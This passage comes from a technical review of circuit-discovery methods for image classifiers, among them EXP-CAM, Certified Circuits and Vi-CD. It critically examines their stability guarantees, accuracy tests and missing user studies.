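Kwon and colleagues asked 33 participants to rate the circuits, which scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the photograph, 4.0 for showing diverse concepts, and 4.45 for representing what several photographs had in common. More than 90 per cent found the connections appropriate, and 70 per cent thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. Kwon and colleagues report no ratings for random circuits, which matters because participants in the NeuroCartography study often saw a common theme in random sets of patches.

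The circuits can also help explain a mistake. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Setting a circuit for soccer balls to zero raised the score for the correct class, and so did doubling the activations of a circuit for black, dog-like objects. The AEVis case studies did not include this kind of repair, but this too is a single example, and the higher score may not have corrected the prediction.

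### Starting from a minimal image

EXP-CAM simplifies each image before analysing the classifier. For each image, Suhail and colleagues train a small network to produce a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while preserving the prediction and the activations in several layers. The remaining pixels must still do so when random noise replaces the background. EXP-CAM then runs the masked image through the classifier, keeps the most active channels in each layer, and scores each connection by the size of its weights times the activation of its source.

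In their example, ResNet-18 still recognised an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, from about 5 per cent of the pixels, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. Suhail and colleagues attribute the rise to the missing background. But because the output changed, the circuit describes how the network processes the dog without its background, which may differ from how it processed the original photograph. The connection scores also ignore the sign of the weights, so they don't distinguish inhibitory connections from excitatory ones.

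Suhail and colleagues can get different masks for the same image by changing how strongly they penalise large or scattered areas. Each mask is therefore one of several possible explanations, like the non-unique paths of earlier methods.

### Certifying a circuit

All of these circuits depend on the example images. If replacing one photograph of a crocodile with another changes the circuit, it says as much about the choice of photographs as about the network. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, measure this dependence and prove a limit on it. Their procedure works with any method that turns a set of example images into a list of channels or connections:

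1. Delete each example image with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and run the method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method selects each channel.
3. Certify a channel as "in" if its true selection rate *p* is above a threshold τ, or as "out" if 1 − *p* is above τ. Otherwise abstain and leave the channel out of the circuit.

The main experiments with image networks start with 50 images per class and delete each image with probability 0.6, so each run uses about 20. The threshold is 0.95. Because the program estimates *p* from 1,000 runs, it certifies a channel only if the evidence is strong enough to give 99.9 per cent confidence in all its decisions together.

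#### What the certificate guarantees

The guarantee covers up to *r* changes to the example set, where a change means adding, removing or replacing an image:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose two example sets differ in one image. With probability $p_{\text{del}}$, the random deletion removes that image, and the method sees the same data either way. The selection rate can therefore differ by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}$ between the two sets, and by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ after *r* changes. A channel selected in most runs before the changes will still be selected in most runs afterwards if

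$$p-\big(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\big)\ge\tfrac12$$

Solving this for *r*, with τ in place of *p*, gives the formula. With the image settings, the fraction is 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the certificate covers a change to one photograph out of 50.

The guarantee is also slightly weaker than Anani and colleagues describe. Their theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after the change, and they conclude that the certified circuit does too. But the proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side, which rules out a change from "in" to "out" but not from "in" to "abstain". Suppose the method selects a channel in every run, so *p* is 1 and the channel is certified "in". Someone then replaces one photograph with an unusual one that pushes the channel out of the selection in every run that includes it. That photograph is absent from 60 per cent of the runs, so *p* falls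 to 0.6. This is still a majority, but it is below 0.95, so the program would abstain and the channel would drop out of the circuit.

The certificate does not cover the channels on which the program abstained, and a new photograph could bring one of them into the circuit. It also does not cover retraining the network, altering the pixels of a test image or switching to a different selection method. Anani and colleagues mention parallel work in which Hadad, Katz and Bassan keep the circuit fixed and prove that it stays faithful under small changes to the input, but so far only for small networks and datasets.

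Above all, a stable circuit can be wrong. A method that always returned the first 100 channels, whatever the images, would pass with a selection rate of 1. The five channels that Summit found to be active on every class would probably also be stable for every class, although they don't help distinguish one class from another. In the image experiments, the program certifies only channels, and the drawing includes every connection between the certified channels without scoring those connections.

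#### Why the circuits beat the whole network

Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101. For each circuit, they set all channels outside it to zero and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class. For each method, the table shows the circuit size with the highest accuracy. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that fool classifiers, OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses and settings, and the ImageNet-C images here are slightly out of focus.

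| Test images | Accuracy, whole network | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Channels kept, ordinary | Channels kept, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |

Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept itself and therefore work on unfamiliar images. But a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent on this test, because "crocodile" is the correct answer for every image. Unlike Yu and colleagues with their one-class networks, Anani and colleagues don't report how often a circuit misclassifies images of other classes as its own.

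The results for another dataset, ImageNet-O, give a concrete reason for this concern. Its photographs show objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, yet the certified circuits reach an "accuracy" of 98 per cent on them, so the label counted as correct can't be the object's name.

The certified circuits' high scores also count against their faithfulness to the network. On ImageNet-A, the whole network classifies about 7 per cent of the images correctly and the circuits about 94 per cent, so their outputs must differ on at least 87 per cent. A circuit that explained the network's behaviour on these images would reproduce its mistakes. These circuits may be good detectors for one class, but they don't show what the network did with the images it misclassified.

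The gain on ImageNet also depends on how the underlying method ranks channels. The table uses relevance, a gradient-based score. Certification raised accuracy only from 80 to 82 per cent when the score was activation, and from 81 to 82 per cent when it was rank. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

#### How stable the circuits are in practice

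The evidence that certified circuits are stable is stronger. In 40 runs on the same images with different random deletions, the certified circuits for a class had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.973. When Anani and colleagues extracted circuits again from the unfamiliar datasets, the certified circuits usually overlapped more with the ImageNet circuits than ordinary circuits did, although the results for ImageNet-O varied widely.

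A simpler procedure, which keeps every channel selected in more than half of the runs, improved on a single run but was clearly less accurate than certification. This suggests that the strict threshold contributes to certification's accuracy. For digital watches, most of the channels that certification excluded responded to hands and wrists, while those it kept responded to dials and watch faces. If the network relies on wrists to recognise watches, however, an explanation should show them. An unstable channel may have been selected by accident, or it may detect something present in only some of the photographs.

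Certification takes little extra time because the program can store each image's scores and reuse them. A certified circuit took 2.4 seconds and an ordinary one 1.0. Guarantees that cover more changes need more images. Covering 59 changes requires deleting each image with probability 0.99, which would leave about 60 per cent of runs with no images if there were only 50. With 1,000 images per class, certified circuits at this level still did better than ordinary ones.

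### Vision transformers: connections without channels

Some of these methods also work on vision transformers if each number in a layer's output is treated as a channel. When Kwon and colleagues removed their circuits from three such networks, average accuracy fell from 73.6 to 39.7 per cent, whereas random removal left it at 72.8 per cent. Selecting units from examples and removing them therefore works in both kinds of network, but the units are connected differently. A convolutional channel has a grid of weights for each channel in the layer below. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and all later components read from it.

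Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use this in a method called Vi-CD. Its units are attention heads, which move information between the patches of an image, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. Because the input to a component is a sum of earlier outputs, Vi-CD can test a single connection by replacing one term of the sum, without removing the component that produced it.

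The replacement isn't zero. For each image *x*, Vi-CD uses a copy *x̃* from which an image-editing program has removed the object and filled in the gap. The input to component *v* is then

$$\text{in}_v=\sum_u\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the output of an earlier component and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. The program tries the replacement on one connection after another and makes it permanent if the score for the class barely changes. What remains is the circuit.

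This avoids one weakness of ablation, because the replacement values come from a realistic image. However, the background is the same in both versions, so a connection that carries only background information looks unimportant. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object. But if a transformer recognised bees by the flowers around them, as ResNet-50 partly does, the circuit found by Vi-CD would not show this. Background information also still reaches the output through connections outside the circuit, so the circuit's accuracy may depend on it.

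The circuits for ViT-B, a standard transformer, preserved almost all the accuracy on their class with less than 10 per cent of the connections. Faster methods estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and the best of these needed about ten times as many connections. The test again used only images of the circuit's own class.

Żukowska and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a better control. They extracted circuits for typographic attacks, in which a word written on a photograph makes the network name the word instead of the object. Weakening the text's signal along these circuits reduced the success of attacks with large text from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Weakening random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. For text around the border of the image, accuracy on clean photographs fell further,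 from 57.1 to 49.9 per cent.

Two of these circuits for the same class, extracted from different images, have a Jaccard coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. If they are equally large, 11 to 25 per cent of the connections in each are missing from the other. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy and suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits instead of a single true one. Connections close to the cut-off could also cause some of the differences, even in a network without redundancy. The higher figure of 0.973 for certified circuits isn't comparable, because it comes from repeated runs on the same images.

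### Tests that the methods have in common and tests they lack

The four methods with the most extensive tests differ in what they draw and in how they checked it.

| Method | Unit | How it scores a connection | Intervention test | Stability test | Test with readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues, NeurFlow | Groups of channels | Integrated gradients, added up over the group | Removing or keeping core channels, compared with random ones | Different numbers of patches; on average, at least 14 of 16 core channels stay the same | None reported |
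| Kwon and colleagues, Granular Concept Circuits | Channels | Fall in the target when the source is zero, if their top images overlap | Removing circuits, compared with random and outside channels | Different cut-offs | Ratings by 33 people |
| Anani and colleagues, Certified Circuits | Channels, in image networks | No score; draws all connections between certified channels | Keeping only the circuit | Proof for small changes to the examples; repeated runs; new datasets | None reported |
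| Żukowska and colleagues, Vi-CD | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Change in the class score when the signal comes from an image without the object | Keeping only the circuit; weakening it, compared with random circuits | Circuits from different images of a class | None reported |

Vi-CD also uses a less obvious kind of grouping, giving all the attention heads in a layer a single shared input to reduce the number of connections. ViT-B has 12 heads per layer, so one line into this input represents up to 12 connections, and the drawing doesn't show which heads use the signal. Sharing the input doesn't change the network's computation, but it means the program can't keep a connection to one head while dropping those to the other 11.

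Because certification works with any selection method, it could also test the grouping of channels. Someone could run NeurFlow on many random subsets of the images and count how often two channels share a group. Pairs that are grouped together in nearly every run would be safer to draw as one unit.

The largest gap is the lack of tests with readers. The 33 participants judged whether circuits looked relevant and sensible, which people can do without learning anything about the network. A better test would use Olah and colleagues' standard, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of an edit. Participants could look at a circuit for bees and guess whether removing the petal group would change the network's answer for a particular photograph. Researchers could then compare those guesses with what the network does, and with the guesses of people who saw only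 the photograph.
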